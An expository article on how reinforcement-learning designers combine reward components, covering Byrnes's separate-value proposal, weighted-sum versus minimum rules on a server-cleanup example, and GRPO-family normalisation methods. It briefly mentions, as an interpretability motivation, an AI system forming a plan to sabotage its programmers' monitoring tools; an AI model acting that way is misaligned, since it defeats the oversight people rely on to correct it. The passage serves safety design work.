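# Combining reward components: weighted sums, the minimum rule and the rules between them

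## What is combined, and how the rule changes the choice

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by scoring what it does. The agent takes an action, its situation changes, and it receives a number called the reward. Nobody tells the agent which action was right. It tries different actions, and the learning algorithm makes the ones that led to more reward more likely in future. Reward often comes late. For example, a chess program gets its reward at the end of the game, so the algorithm has to work out which of forty earlier moves deserve the credit.

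An agent's policy assigns a probability to every possible action in each situation. A value function estimates how much reward the agent will collect in the long run if it takes a given action now, so an action that earns no immediate reward can still have a high value because of what usually follows it. Many agents use the policy to select a few promising actions and the value function to compare them.

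Developers train language models with the same framework. The policy is the model, and an action can be the next piece of text or a whole response. The developer gives the model a prompt, has it generate responses and scores them, either with a second model that predicts which responses people prefer or with a program that checks the answer. Training then makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Some training methods also learn a value function, while others instead compare several responses to the same prompt.

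In either setting, the reward usually has parts. A designer may want an agent to finish its task, follow instructions and leave everything else intact, and may write a separate score for each. A reward component is one such score, computed separately and with its own meaning to the designer. A component value is the predicted long-run total of one reward component if the agent takes a given action. The agent can take only one action at a time, so it needs an aggregation rule, a function that turns the list of component scores or values into one ranking of actions. The field that studies this problem is multi-objective reinforcement learning. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert name the choice of this function as one of the field's main research questions in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*.

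### Byrnes's proposal

Designers usually add up the reward components before the learner receives them. *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021), proposes adding them later. Byrnes assumes that the reward of a future general AI system will be a sum of many parts that mean different things to the programmers. Early in training, one part might reward predicting speech sounds correctly. Later, one might reward following yesterday's command and another following last week's. His system receives the components separately and learns to predict each one, so a neural network would have, say, twenty value outputs instead of one. The system adds the predictions only when it has to compare options.

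Byrnes gives two reasons why some summing has to remain. To rank options, the agent needs one number for each. Training the policy also takes one number, because training adjusts how likely an option is to be considered at all. His proposal allows other rules for comparing options but leaves policy training unchanged. The system sums the errors in its component predictions, and the total strengthens or weakens the policy's habits as before. If the comparison also uses a plain sum, the system behaves exactly like an ordinary one.

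Byrnes's first reason for predicting reward components separately is to see where a value comes from. Suppose a programmer discovers that the system is considering a thought about its own thinking. The thought could be part of a plan to sabotage the programmer's monitoring tools, or it could be a harmless improvement in the system's reasoning. A single value would be high in both cases, so the programmer could not use it to tell them apart. With separate predictions, the programmer can look up which component the high value comes from, however long the chain between the thought and the eventual reward. Byrnes's modest aim is for the reward system to be "less than totally useless for interpretability".

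Smith and colleagues favour the multi-objective approach, but they caution that an agent with many objectives may be no easier to predict, because the number of ways the objectives can balance out grows exponentially with the number of objectives. Both points can hold, since it is easier to explain afterwards why one plan scored well than to predict which plan the agent will choose.

The second reason to predict reward components separately is that it lets the programmer immediately change what the agent pursues. Byrnes imagines an alien who deletes a person's desire for the respect of people they admire. The person's jokes still get laughs, but the laughter no longer feels like anything, and after a few rounds they stop joking. Habits less directly tied to that reward last longer, so someone who became a football fan to fit in may keep watching for quite a while. An agent with a single learned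 value also adapts slowly when its reward changes, because it keeps its old predictions until experience corrects them. Byrnes doesn't consider retraining from scratch a solution, because he would be surprised if it took less than a year for an early general AI. With separate predictions, the programmer can drop a component, and the agent's next comparison runs without it.

One reader objected that only some agents have this lag, and argued that an agent that plans with an explicit model of the world can look ahead, find that futures full of social approval are now worth nothing, and change course immediately. Byrnes did not quite accept this, mainly because agents that plan with a model come in many designs. He also raised the difficulty that dropping a component changes how options are compared, while the policy keeps proposing whatever it has learned to propose. His answer is that the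 old ideas still come up but score poorly as soon as the system evaluates them, and that the system would almost certainly evaluate clever new plans, which are the ones he considers dangerous. Dropping a component therefore doesn't let the programmer immediately change actions the agent takes from habit, without evaluating them.

Byrnes guessed that the extra value outputs would add a few percent to the computation, whereas a separate policy for each component would require several times as much. He labelled the post brainstorming and had found no test of the idea, though readers soon pointed him to successor features, an existing method that learns separate predictions in a similar way.

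Once the reward components are predicted separately, the programmer can multiply each component's value by a chosen weight before adding them, and can change the weights at any time. A weight of zero leaves a component out. More generally, the programmer can combine the values with a nonlinear function. Byrnes's example is the minimum: "only do something if all the various components of the reward function endorse it". In the post he said only that this could be useful, but he later made a fuller case for vetoes.

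### Four plans and three rules

Suppose an agent must free space on a company's nearly full shared server. It has predicted three component values for each of four plans. A value of zero means the plan is no better or worse than doing nothing on that component.

| Plan | Task progress | Obedience | Avoidance of side effects | Sum | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 9 | 2 | −4 | 7 | −4 |
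| Careful | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Minimal | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fast plan is to delete every large old folder at once, including some that colleagues still need. The careful plan is to ask the owners first, though a file is still occasionally lost. The minimal plan is to empty only the recycle bins. A plan can score better than doing nothing on side effects because a full server would crash other people's programs, and freeing a little space prevents that. The numbers are invented, and chosen so that the choice of plan depends on the rule.

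A weighted sum multiplies each component's value by a weight and adds the results, giving w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃, where each v is a value and each w is its weight. This is the dot product of the value and weight vectors. When every weight is 1, it is the plain sum, and the fast plan scores highest, at 7, with its nine points of progress outweighing its four points of damage.

Byrnes's first two steps can be applied to these numbers. If the programmer leaves out task progress, the fast plan drops to −2, while the careful and minimal plans tie at 3. If the programmer keeps all three components and doubles the weight on side effects, the careful plan scores highest with 7, followed by the minimal plan with 6 and the fast plan with 3. In both cases, the agent's predictions stay the same and only the calculation that combines them changes.

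The highest-minimum rule chooses the action whose lowest component value is highest, that is, the action a for which min(v₁(a), v₂(a), v₃(a)) is largest. The lowest values are −4, 1, 1.5 and 0, so the rule picks the minimal plan. No amount of task progress could make the rule choose the fast plan, because only the plan's lowest value counts. For the same reason, the careful plan loses to the minimal plan by half a point on side effects, even though it makes twice the progress and is more obedient.

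The unanimity rule allows an action only if every component reaches its approval threshold, the lowest value at which that component counts as endorsing the action. If no action qualifies, the agent takes a default action fixed in advance, such as doing nothing or asking a person. With all thresholds at zero, the fast plan fails on side effects and the other three pass. The rule does not rank the plans that pass, so a second rule must choose among them. If that second rule is the largest sum, the agent picks the careful plan, which has a sum of 6.

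Byrnes's sentence about the minimum fits both the highest-minimum rule and the unanimity rule, because taking the minimum of several numbers gives a score for ranking plans, while "endorse" suggests a yes or no. Here "minimum rule" means either one where the difference does not matter. If doing nothing is an option and scores zero on every component, the highest-minimum rule never picks a plan with a negative component, since doing nothing would beat it. Its choice therefore always passes the unanimity test at zero. The rules differ in how they treat the plans that pass. The highest-minimum rule picks the plan whose lowest component is highest, which favours even plans, while the unanimity rule lets the agent choose the plan with the largest total.

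### The decisions a designer faces

The first decision, before choosing any rule, is how to measure each component. Someone could just as well record side effects in units a tenth the size, which would multiply that column by ten without changing the plans. The plain sum then picks the minimal plan, at 18, and the highest-minimum rule picks the careful plan, whose lowest value is now its 2 for obedience. The zero point also matters, but only for some rules. Adding 5 to every plan's side-effect value lets the fast plan pass the unanimity test at zero and win on the sum, but it doesn't change the ranking by plain sum, because every plan gains the same amount. Smith and colleagues call some choice of relative scale unavoidable and list the zero point as a separate open question.

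As the example shows, the combination rule determines whether a large gain on one component can offset a loss on another, and how much total value the agent should give up for balance between components.

A rule that can reject every plan also needs a default action. If the designer raises all three thresholds in the example to 2, no plan qualifies and the agent takes the default action. Doing nothing is an obvious default, but it does harm when a server is about to fill up. With enough objectives and cautious enough settings, an agent might never act, which Smith and colleagues call decision paralysis. They suggest that this "might be a feature rather than a bug", because the moments when an agent is stuck may be good moments to ask a person.

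The designer's last decision is the stage at which to apply the rule. The designer can combine the component scores in the reward as they arrive, so that the learner receives only one number. The designer can also combine the predicted values when the agent compares options, or combine the errors in the signal that trains the policy.

When a weighted sum has fixed weights, the stage at which it is applied doesn't affect which behaviour is best. *AETDICE* (2026) notes that a weighted average of expected totals equals the expected total of the weighted rewards, so the problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning with one reward. With the minimum, the stage can matter. Suppose a plan earns (2, 0) on two components at the first step and (0, 2) at the second. If the designer applies the minimum to each step's reward, the plan earns 0 at both steps. If the designer applies it to the totals,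 (2, 2), the plan scores 2. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) states more generally that where the rule is applied doesn't matter for linear rules but can change the best policy for nonlinear ones.

Combining components with a nonlinear function also makes learning harder. Most methods that learn a value function assume that the value of an action is the reward now plus the value of what comes next. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this additive structure breaks down once a nonlinear function enters the objective. Byrnes's arrangement keeps each component's own prediction additive because it applies the nonlinear function only at the comparison.

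It also means that his system can use a plain sum in the training signal and a different rule in the comparison. Byrnes does not discuss what happens to the policy when the comparison uses the minimum. If the training signal stays a sum, the policy would probably keep favouring proposals like the fast plan, and the comparison would have to reject them each time. A language model that just writes out its response has no such comparison, so its developer's rule has to work through the reward or the training signal, unless the developer adds a step that generates several responses and picks among them.

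## Putting components on one scale and fixing the zero point

The table below returns to the server example. It changes the scores in two ways and leaves the plans themselves alone.

| Change to the scores | Largest sum | Highest minimum | Unanimity at zero allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fast (7) | Minimal (1.5) | Careful, minimal, do nothing |
| Task progress × 0.2 | Careful (3.6) | Careful (0.6) | Careful, minimal, do nothing |
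| Side effects + 5 | Fast (12) | Careful (2) | All four |

Multiplying task progress by 0.2 is the same as measuring it in a unit five times as large. The fast plan's 9 points of progress become 1.8, which is less than its 4 points of damage, so the careful plan now has the highest sum. The choice under the highest-minimum rule also changes to the careful plan, because progress is now the lowest value of both the careful and the minimal plan, and the careful plan makes twice as much of it.

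Adding 5 to every plan's side-effect value does not change the ranking by sum, but it lets the fast plan pass the unanimity test and changes which plan has the highest minimum. The careful plan's lowest value was 1, for side effects. It is now 2, for obedience, which is higher than the minimal plan's lowest value of 1.5.

In a weighted sum, making a component's unit five times as large has the same effect as dividing its weight by five, so a weight means little until the designer has fixed the unit. Moving the zero point doesn't change how plans rank as long as it adds the same constant to every plan's total. A constant added to the reward at each time step breaks this condition, because longer plans receive it more times.

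The highest-minimum rule needs both a common scale and a zero point for each component, because it may compare one plan's progress with another plan's side effects. The unanimity rule needs only a threshold for each component, which serves as the zero point. The scale matters only when several plans pass and a second rule, such as the largest sum, has to choose among them.

### Ways to set the zero and the unit

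In the server example, the designer uses a no-action baseline by subtracting the predicted value of doing nothing from every plan's value. A plan then scores zero if it is as good as doing nothing, so the test is less strict when inaction would be worse. If the full server were about to destroy a day's work, a plan that destroyed half a day's work would count as an improvement and pass. Inverse reward design, which compares several guesses at one reward, also needs a baseline for the minimum over those guesses to be meaningful.

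For a language model, doing nothing would mean giving an empty response. Almost any response is more helpful than an empty one, but hardly any is more harmless. A developer can instead subtract the score of a reference answer, written by a person or by the model before training. A score of zero then means the response is as good as the reference, so few responses reach zero if the reference is very good. Some smooth rules put this difference through a log-sigmoid, a curve that flattens out once a response scores well above the reference.

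Neither baseline sets a unit. The designer can set one by fixing a second point, for example by counting the careful plan as 1 on every component. This divides progress by 3 and obedience by 2, and leaves side effects unchanged. The careful plan then has a sum of 3 and a lowest value of 1, the minimal plan has 2.75 and 0.5, and the fast plan has 0 and −4. Both rules pick the careful plan, as expected, since the designer used it to define the scale.

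Percentiles need no such judgement. The designer collects a calibration set of typical plans and replaces each value with the share of those plans that it beats. If the four plans are used as a tiny calibration set, the careful plan beats two others on every component. The fast plan beats three on progress, two on obedience and none on side effects. The minimal plan beats one on progress, one on obedience and three on side effects. The careful plan again has the highest sum and the highest minimum. But percentiles discard the size of a difference, so the fast plan would get the same side-effect score if its −4 were −400.

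Standardising a component means subtracting its average from each value and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. This keeps the relative sizes of the differences between values. On this scale, the careful plan has both the largest sum and the highest minimum of the four plans, but unanimity at zero still rejects all four. The careful plan fails because its 3 points of progress are just below the average of about 3.4, which the fast plan raises. Without the fast plan on the list, the careful plan would pass. After standardising, zero is a poor threshold for approval because it only marks the average of the options being compared.

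### Standardising in group-relative training

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for training language models, standardises rewards by design. The model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the algorithm scores them. It then calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Because the group's average serves as the baseline, GRPO needs no learned value function.

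When the reward has several components, developers usually add them first and let GRPO standardise the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) showed that this order loses information. Suppose there are two responses and two rewards that can each be 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, their average is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the average and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages don't change. A response that satisfies both rewards therefore gets the same advantage as a response that satisfies only one.

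Liu and colleagues' method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), standardises each reward within the group before adding. When two responses have total rewards of 0 and 1, one of the two rewards is the same for both responses and contributes nothing, so the advantages stay at −0.71 and 0.71. When the totals are 0 and 2, both rewards contribute and the advantages are −1.41 and 1.41. GDPO then standardises the sums across the whole batch of prompts, which stops the advantages from growing with the number of rewards. When they left out this step, training occasionally failed to converge.

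Standardising each reward separately doesn't recover every difference between responses. Suppose the first two of three responses earn only reward A and the third earns only reward B. All totals are 1, so GRPO gives every response an advantage of zero. With equal weights, GDPO does too, because the two standardised rewards are exact opposites and add up to zero. Liu and colleagues, however, use this case as an example where GDPO would give non-zero advantages.

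In their largest set of repeated runs, Liu and colleagues trained small models to call software tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. Averaged over five runs, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it formatted 80.7% of its outputs correctly with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. A model twice that size gained less from GDPO, with accuracy rising from 39.2% to 40.9% and correct formatting from 81.6% to 82.2%. Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. This version does separate totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2, but the small model trained with it formatted 0% of its outputs correctly.

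For mathematics, the two rewards were for a correct answer and for a response of at most 4,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Before this training, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 29.8% on problems from the AIME competition, but 91.5% of its responses were too long. GDPO shortened the responses and kept accuracy nearly unchanged at 29.4%, while accuracy fell to 23.1% with GRPO. Responses also exceeded the limit less often with GDPO than with GRPO. GDPO's advantage was less consistent for larger models and other tests. With 7 billion parameters, GRPO was slightly more accurate on two of the five mathematics benchmarks. In programming with three rewards, the two methods passed about the same number of tests, but GDPO produced fewer bugs and usually fewer overlong responses.

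Adding components before standardising also leaves them on different scales. *Decomposer* (2026), on models that turn music into programs, points out that dividing the total by its standard deviation rescales all components together, so the one that varies most can still dominate. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, found an extreme case when training models on mathematics without an answer key. One reward, between 0 and 1, was the share of the model's own responses that reached the same answer. The other measured the model's confidence in each token, on a scale that depends on the size of its vocabulary. When they added the two before standardising, the confidence reward dominated the gradient, which is used to update the model's parameters, by roughly a factor of ten. The agreement reward had almost no influence, and accuracy on the test problems fell.

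Joarder and colleagues therefore standardised the rewards separately and gave each a weight of 0.5. Training stayed stable longer than with either reward alone, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model still collapsed. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260. They needed an additional penalty on a small fraction of tokens to prevent the collapse. Each of their training curves comes from a single run.

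Standardising within a group also sets each component's zero point at the group's average. This is harmless for a sum but matters if the standardised components are then combined with the minimum rule. A response would pass if it beat its group's average on every component. Even when every response in a group is dangerous, some are less dangerous than average and would pass on safety.

### What standardising does to the weights

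Standardising gives every component that varies the same spread, but it also changes how much each original reward counts. Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, worked out that GDPO in effect weights each original reward by the designer's weight divided by that reward's standard deviation within the prompt's group of responses. The relative weight of two components therefore changes from prompt to prompt and during training. In the paper's experiments, a length reward varied only between 0.61 and about 0.76 among responses that earned it. Whenever all responses in a group earned it, GDPO stretched these small differences to the same spread as any other component.

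Rewards with equal spread can still have unequal influence, because some are easier to earn. In the mathematics experiments, Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5. With GDPO, the share of overlong AIME responses changed by only 1.3 and 0.6 percentage points, and it rose clearly only at a length weight of 0.25. Whatever the weights, the model learned to write short responses within about the first 100 steps and lost some correctness in the process.

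He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, adjust the weights during training because the model learns different rewards at different speeds. Once the model has nearly mastered a component, the remaining differences between responses on that component are mostly noise. In their example, GDPO turns fluctuations of 0.05 into advantages of up to 1.41, close to the 1.73 that a real difference produces on the other component, and the noise reverses the order of two responses. Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting (SAW) weights each component in proportion to its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the average. This coefficient is about 0.1 for a format check that 99% of responses pass and 3 for one that only 10% pass, so SAW gives the harder check about thirty times the weight.

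The gains from SAW are small. On tool calling, adding it to GDPO raised accuracy from 33.8% to 34.0% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 35.6% to 36.6% for the 3-billion-parameter model. On summaries marked out of 20, the score rose from 18.80 to 19.07. He and colleagues averaged four evaluations of each trained model, which does not show how much the results vary between training runs. But SAW adds less than 3% to the time per training step.

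Dividing by the average also makes a weighted sum depend on the zero point, which it otherwise would not. If a component has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, its coefficient is 0.5. Adding 5 to every score reduces the coefficient to about 0.08 without changing the differences between responses. He and colleagues have to add such a constant when a reward can be negative, and they list this dependence as a limitation. The constant can also change the order of the components, although they state that it preserves it. For example, a second component whose coefficient stays at 0.3 would rank below the first before the shift and above it afterwards.

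*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods alongside its own over several training runs. The models translated questions into database queries and received separate rewards for correct format, a query that runs and the right result.

| Average accuracy on database queries | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65.4% | 70.9% |
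| GDPO | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| GDPO with SAW | 65.9% | 72.2% |

GDPO beat GRPO at both sizes, though at 3 billion parameters the standard deviation between its runs was 1.7 points, almost as large as its lead. SAW removed most of GDPO's lead on the smaller model and helped the larger one slightly. These results support standardising each component separately as a reasonable default, but give little reason to expect much from SAW.

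Verma (2026) reports a contrary result in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training runs on a small budget. Chapter 45 describes four attempts to standardise five reward components separately for an agent that searches for information, including answer accuracy, whether the retrieved sources supported the answer, and the cost of the search. None of the attempts beat the agent he had already trained on a single combined reward. Verma also uses the name GDPO for his method, but says it is not NVIDIA's method of the same name, although it shares the central step of standardising each reward within the group.

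Verma attributes this to the components not being independent. An agent that searches well tends to give better-supported answers and to spend more, so its advantage for accuracy and its penalty for cost partly cancel. The four failures are weaker evidence than the clear negative result Verma considers them to be for this kind of task, because one run crashed or was unstable, another ran out of memory around step 213, and he has no recorded measurement for the best point of the first. Only the last run, which had learned nothing by about step 250, is a reasonably direct test. His combined reward also made the other components depend on a correct answer, so the comparison tests more than whether to add or standardise first.

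### Components that overlap

Components that rise and fall together have the opposite effect to Verma's, because a sum counts what they share more than once. Suppose the server's designer adds a score for complaints about lost files, and it equals the side-effect score for every plan. The sum now counts the damage twice, which is the same as doubling the weight on side effects, so it picks the careful plan instead of the fast one. The highest-minimum rule still picks the minimal plan, because repeating a number in a list doesn't change the lowest one.

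When components partly overlap, the effect depends on their correlation, which is 1 for standardised components that always move together and 0 for unrelated ones. For example, two standardised components might have weights of 1 and 0.3 and a correlation of 0.8. Each component's covariance with the sum, which measures how strongly the two move together, is its own weight plus the other's weight times the correlation. That is 1.24 for the first component and 1.10 for the second, so the sum follows the second almost as closely as the first, even though the second has less than a third of the first's weight.

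Whether correlation between components needs correcting depends on what the designer meant by the weights. If each weight is the value of earning that reward, a response that earns two rewards should get credit for both, and correlation is no problem. If a weight of 0.3 on format is meant to limit how far format influences training, correlation defeats that purpose. Olaleye and colleagues take the second view. Their method, Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization (WAS-PO), first whitens the standardised components, which means converting them into uncorrelated ones that stay as close as possible to the originals. It then applies the designer's weights to the uncorrelated versions. If w is the list of weights and Σ the table of correlations, the weights that act on the standardised components are Σ^(−1/2)w.

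Some of these effective weights can be negative. If two components have weights a and b, with a larger, the second component's effective weight is negative exactly when the correlation between them exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²). For weights of 1 and 0.3, this threshold is 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the effective weights are 2.94 and −2.01, so training penalizes a component the designer meant to reward.

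Olaleye and colleagues saw this happen on school mathematics problems. One reward was for a correct answer and the other, with a weight of 0.3, was for a correct answer in the requested format. The two were almost identical early in training. WAS-PO gave the largest advantages to correct answers that lacked the requested format, and the average format reward fell from 0.67 at step 10 to 0.13 at step 500, while accuracy kept rising. With GDPO, both rewards rose. The correlation under WAS-PO had dropped to about 0.41 by step 50, but the method averages its estimate over many past steps, so it kept the negative weight longer than the current data justified.

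In tool calling with three rewards, WAS-PO reached a weighted training reward 3.8% higher than GDPO's and was ahead in all seven paired runs. The improvement did not carry over to problems kept out of training, where WAS-PO's accuracy score was 0.438 and GDPO's was 0.446, a difference within the noise. With four rewards, WAS-PO scored about 0.03 lower than GDPO, and plain GRPO did at least as well as GDPO. With two rewards, WAS-PO trailed GDPO even in training.

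WAS-PO also standardises across the whole batch, while GDPO standardises within each prompt's group, so the comparison mixes two changes. Using the batch-wide average moves the zero point, and responses to easy prompts tend to come out positive even when they are ordinary for that prompt. Olaleye and colleagues separated the two changes only for two rewards and three runs, where batch-wide standardising looked like the more probable cause of the loss. They do not recommend WAS-PO for improving accuracy on new problems. They advise merging rewards that measure nearly the same thing, or leaving them unwhitened.

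## Fixed weights: what a weighted sum can and cannot choose

Once the designer has fixed each component's unit, the weights set the exchange rates between components. With a weight of 1 on task progress and 1.5 on side effects, one point of damage cancels 1.5 points of progress. Only the ratios between weights affect which plan has the highest sum, because multiplying every weight by ten multiplies every total by ten and leaves the ranking unchanged.

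In the server example, if w is the weight on side effects and the other two weights are 1, the fast plan scores 11 − 4w, the careful plan 5 + w and the minimal plan 3 + 1.5w. The fast plan has the highest score when w is below 1.2, the careful plan when w is between 1.2 and 4, and the minimal plan when w is above 4. A designer who wants the careful plan might therefore set w to 1.5.

That weight works for these four plans but may fail for another set. Suppose that on another server the fast plan makes 20 points of progress instead of 9 and does the same damage. At w = 1.5 it scores 16 and beats the careful plan, which still scores 6.5. At any weight w, the fast plan beats the careful plan when its progress exceeds 3 + 5w, which is 10.5 points at a weight of 1.5 and 503 points at a weight of 100. A larger weight raises this threshold, but enough progress can exceed it at any fixed weight.

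If the designer knows that progress can never exceed 20 points, any weight above 3.4 keeps the fast plan from beating the careful one. But at weights above 4, the agent prefers the minimal plan, which makes half as much progress as the careful plan and scores only half a point better on side effects. A weight high enough to rule out serious harm can make the agent sacrifice a lot of progress to avoid trivial harm. Here, only weights between 3.4 and 4 avoid both problems.

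### Options that no weights select

Some options lose under every choice of weights. If two components give three options the values (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), a weighted sum never picks (4, 4). Yet none of the three is Pareto-dominated, because no other option is at least as good on both components and better on one. The highest-minimum rule picks (4, 4), and a designer who wants some of each component might well agree.

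With nonnegative weights a and b, the three options score 10a, 10b and 4a + 4b. The larger of 10a and 10b is at least their average, 5a + 5b. Unless both weights are zero, that average is more than 4a + 4b, so (4, 4) always scores below one of the extremes.

The general result comes from multi-objective optimisation. An option has the highest weighted sum for some non-negative weights, not all zero, exactly when no weighted average of the available options is better on every component. The average of (10, 0) and (0, 10) is (5, 5), which beats the compromise (4, 4) on both components, so no such weights give the compromise the highest sum. If the compromise were (6, 6), equal weights would select it.

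On a graph with one component on each axis, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Maximising the sum means pushing this line outward to the last option or options it touches. These lie on the edge of the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the options. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) describe the options that no weights can select as lying in concave regions of the Pareto front, the set of options that are not Pareto-dominated.

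This also makes tuning abrupt. When b is slightly larger than a, the agent picks (0, 10). If the designer raises a just above b, the agent jumps to (10, 0), and no weight in between produces the compromise. An agent that chooses between the extremes at random can average (5, 5), but each outcome is still one-sided.

### The case for adding

A weighted sum has two advantages over the minimum. If all weights are positive, it never picks a Pareto-dominated option, because the better option also has the higher total. The highest-minimum rule ranks (1, 5) and (1, 3) equally, because the minimum of both is 1. With fixed weights, the designer can also use any standard learning algorithm.

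The strongest theoretical argument for adding is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi was concerned with how a society should combine the preferences of its members. His theorem also covers reward components if each component counts as preferring whatever gives it the higher expected value. It is about choices between gambles, meaning options with uncertain outcomes, and it has three premises:

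- Each component ranks gambles consistently.
- The overall ranking of gambles is consistent in the same sense.
- If every component is indifferent between two gambles, the overall ranking is indifferent too.

The overall ranking must therefore follow some weighted sum of the components' utilities. If it must also put one gamble above another whenever every component does, none of the weights needs to be negative.

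"Consistently" here means satisfying the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains with examples. The ranking must cover every pair of gambles and contain no cycles. It must be continuous, so that for any good, middling and bad option, some gamble between the good and the bad one is exactly as desirable as the middling one. It must also satisfy independence, which means, for example, that someone who prefers an apple to a banana should prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate, even if the coin is biased.

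The overall ranking produced by the highest-minimum rule violates independence. The rule scores both (10, 0) and (0, 10) at 0. By independence, a coin toss between them should be worth no more than either. But the toss has expected values of (5, 5), so the rule scores it at 5.

A designer could instead take the minimum in each possible outcome and then average. The toss then scores 0 and independence holds, but the rule now picks a certain (4, 4) over the toss, even though both components rank the toss higher because it is worth 5 to each.

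Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. It also applies to utilities, which already reflect how bad a large loss is compared with a small one. If losing 8 points is more than twice as bad as losing 4, the designer has to transform the score before adding it. The theorem also assumes that the component values are correct, so it does not address the problem of a designer who uses the minimum because any one of the predictions could be badly wrong.

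### Whether one reward is enough

Researchers also disagree about whether an agent should receive its reward as a single number at all. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximising reward in a rich environment. For example, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would need perception to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, memory to find them, and social skill to persuade children to make less mess. They write that "a scalar reward signal", meaning a single number, "can represent weighted combinations of objectives". They prefer a general method to specialised multi-objective ones, arguing that a solution to the general problem also solves the special cases.

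Vamplew and colleagues accept that one reward can be enough for an agent to acquire knowledge or learn by imitation, but they object that a weighted sum cannot reach every compromise, as the example above shows. Some priorities can't be reduced to a single number, such as a rule that always puts safety first and uses progress only to break ties. They also reverse the argument about generality, since a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry. Like Byrnes, they value separate rewards because they let the agent adapt quickly when its goals change.

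They also appeal to biology. Evolution selects for reproduction alone but has produced animals with many drives that work on different timescales. An animal must respond to pain immediately but can put off eating for hours or days. A defender of the single reward could answer that one objective giving rise to many is exactly the hypothesis. In a later summary, *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (2023), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues grant that an agent trained on one reward might develop internal rewards, but they consider it more practical to build in several from the start.

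In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley worry mainly about safety. To show how much ability a simple reward can produce, Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns one point for each round pebble it collects and might eventually learn to build tools, persuade people to help or found a pebble-collecting company. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley think this agent resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about a machine that pursues one trivial goal at the expense of everything else.

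Some readers thought this attacked a claim nobody had made, because the hypothesis itself doesn't say that reward is a single number. Vamplew and colleagues replied that the paper defines it as one, and that Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the paper, had told them after a talk in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

A better defence is that the designer can apply a nonlinear function to the components and give the agent the result as its single reward. That would make (4, 4) available. Vamplew and colleagues respond with a case where the agent must maximise one objective as long as another ends above a threshold. The second objective's total may pass the threshold and later fall below it, so the designer can't calculate the reward until the task is over. The agent learns slowly because it gets no feedback until then. In an environment with chance events, it also needs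 to know the running total of each objective to choose well, so it might as well learn from the separate rewards directly. Vamplew and colleagues concede that multi-objective learning generally takes more computation, especially with many objectives, and that its algorithms are less mature.

One commenter asked what splitting the reward into channels offered beyond the obvious. The reply was that separate rewards are easier to specify correctly and make the best trade-off easier to learn. Another commenter thought the arguments in *Reward is enough* would equally support the claim that physics is enough, which would be true but wouldn't help anyone design a reward.

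Bowling and colleagues showed when a single reward can express a goal. They add a fifth axiom to the four above, which requires that adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. A reward calculated from the latest observation and action is enough exactly when all five axioms hold. The minimum of the final totals breaks the fifth, because an early gain on one component can change which total ends up lowest. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that using a reward excludes goals whose outcomes are incomparable or have no common measure. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no suitable reward in some environments, but provides efficient algorithms that find one if it exists.

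The two sides are partly answering different questions. Silver and colleagues ask whether one reward can produce a capable agent, and Vamplew and colleagues ask whether it can produce the right trade-offs. A single reward could produce a capable agent that makes the wrong trade-offs. The proven limits are narrower than either title suggests. The convex-hull limit applies to weighted sums, and a single reward calculated in another way can avoid it, though this makes learning harder.

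### Choosing the weights

The most common way to choose the weights is trial and error. The designer trains an agent, looks at what it does and adjusts the weights. Each trial can take a full training run, and the effect of a change is hard to predict. In their work on side effects, Vamplew and colleagues found that, for some problems, a single-reward agent took much longer to tune to behave safely than a multi-objective one.

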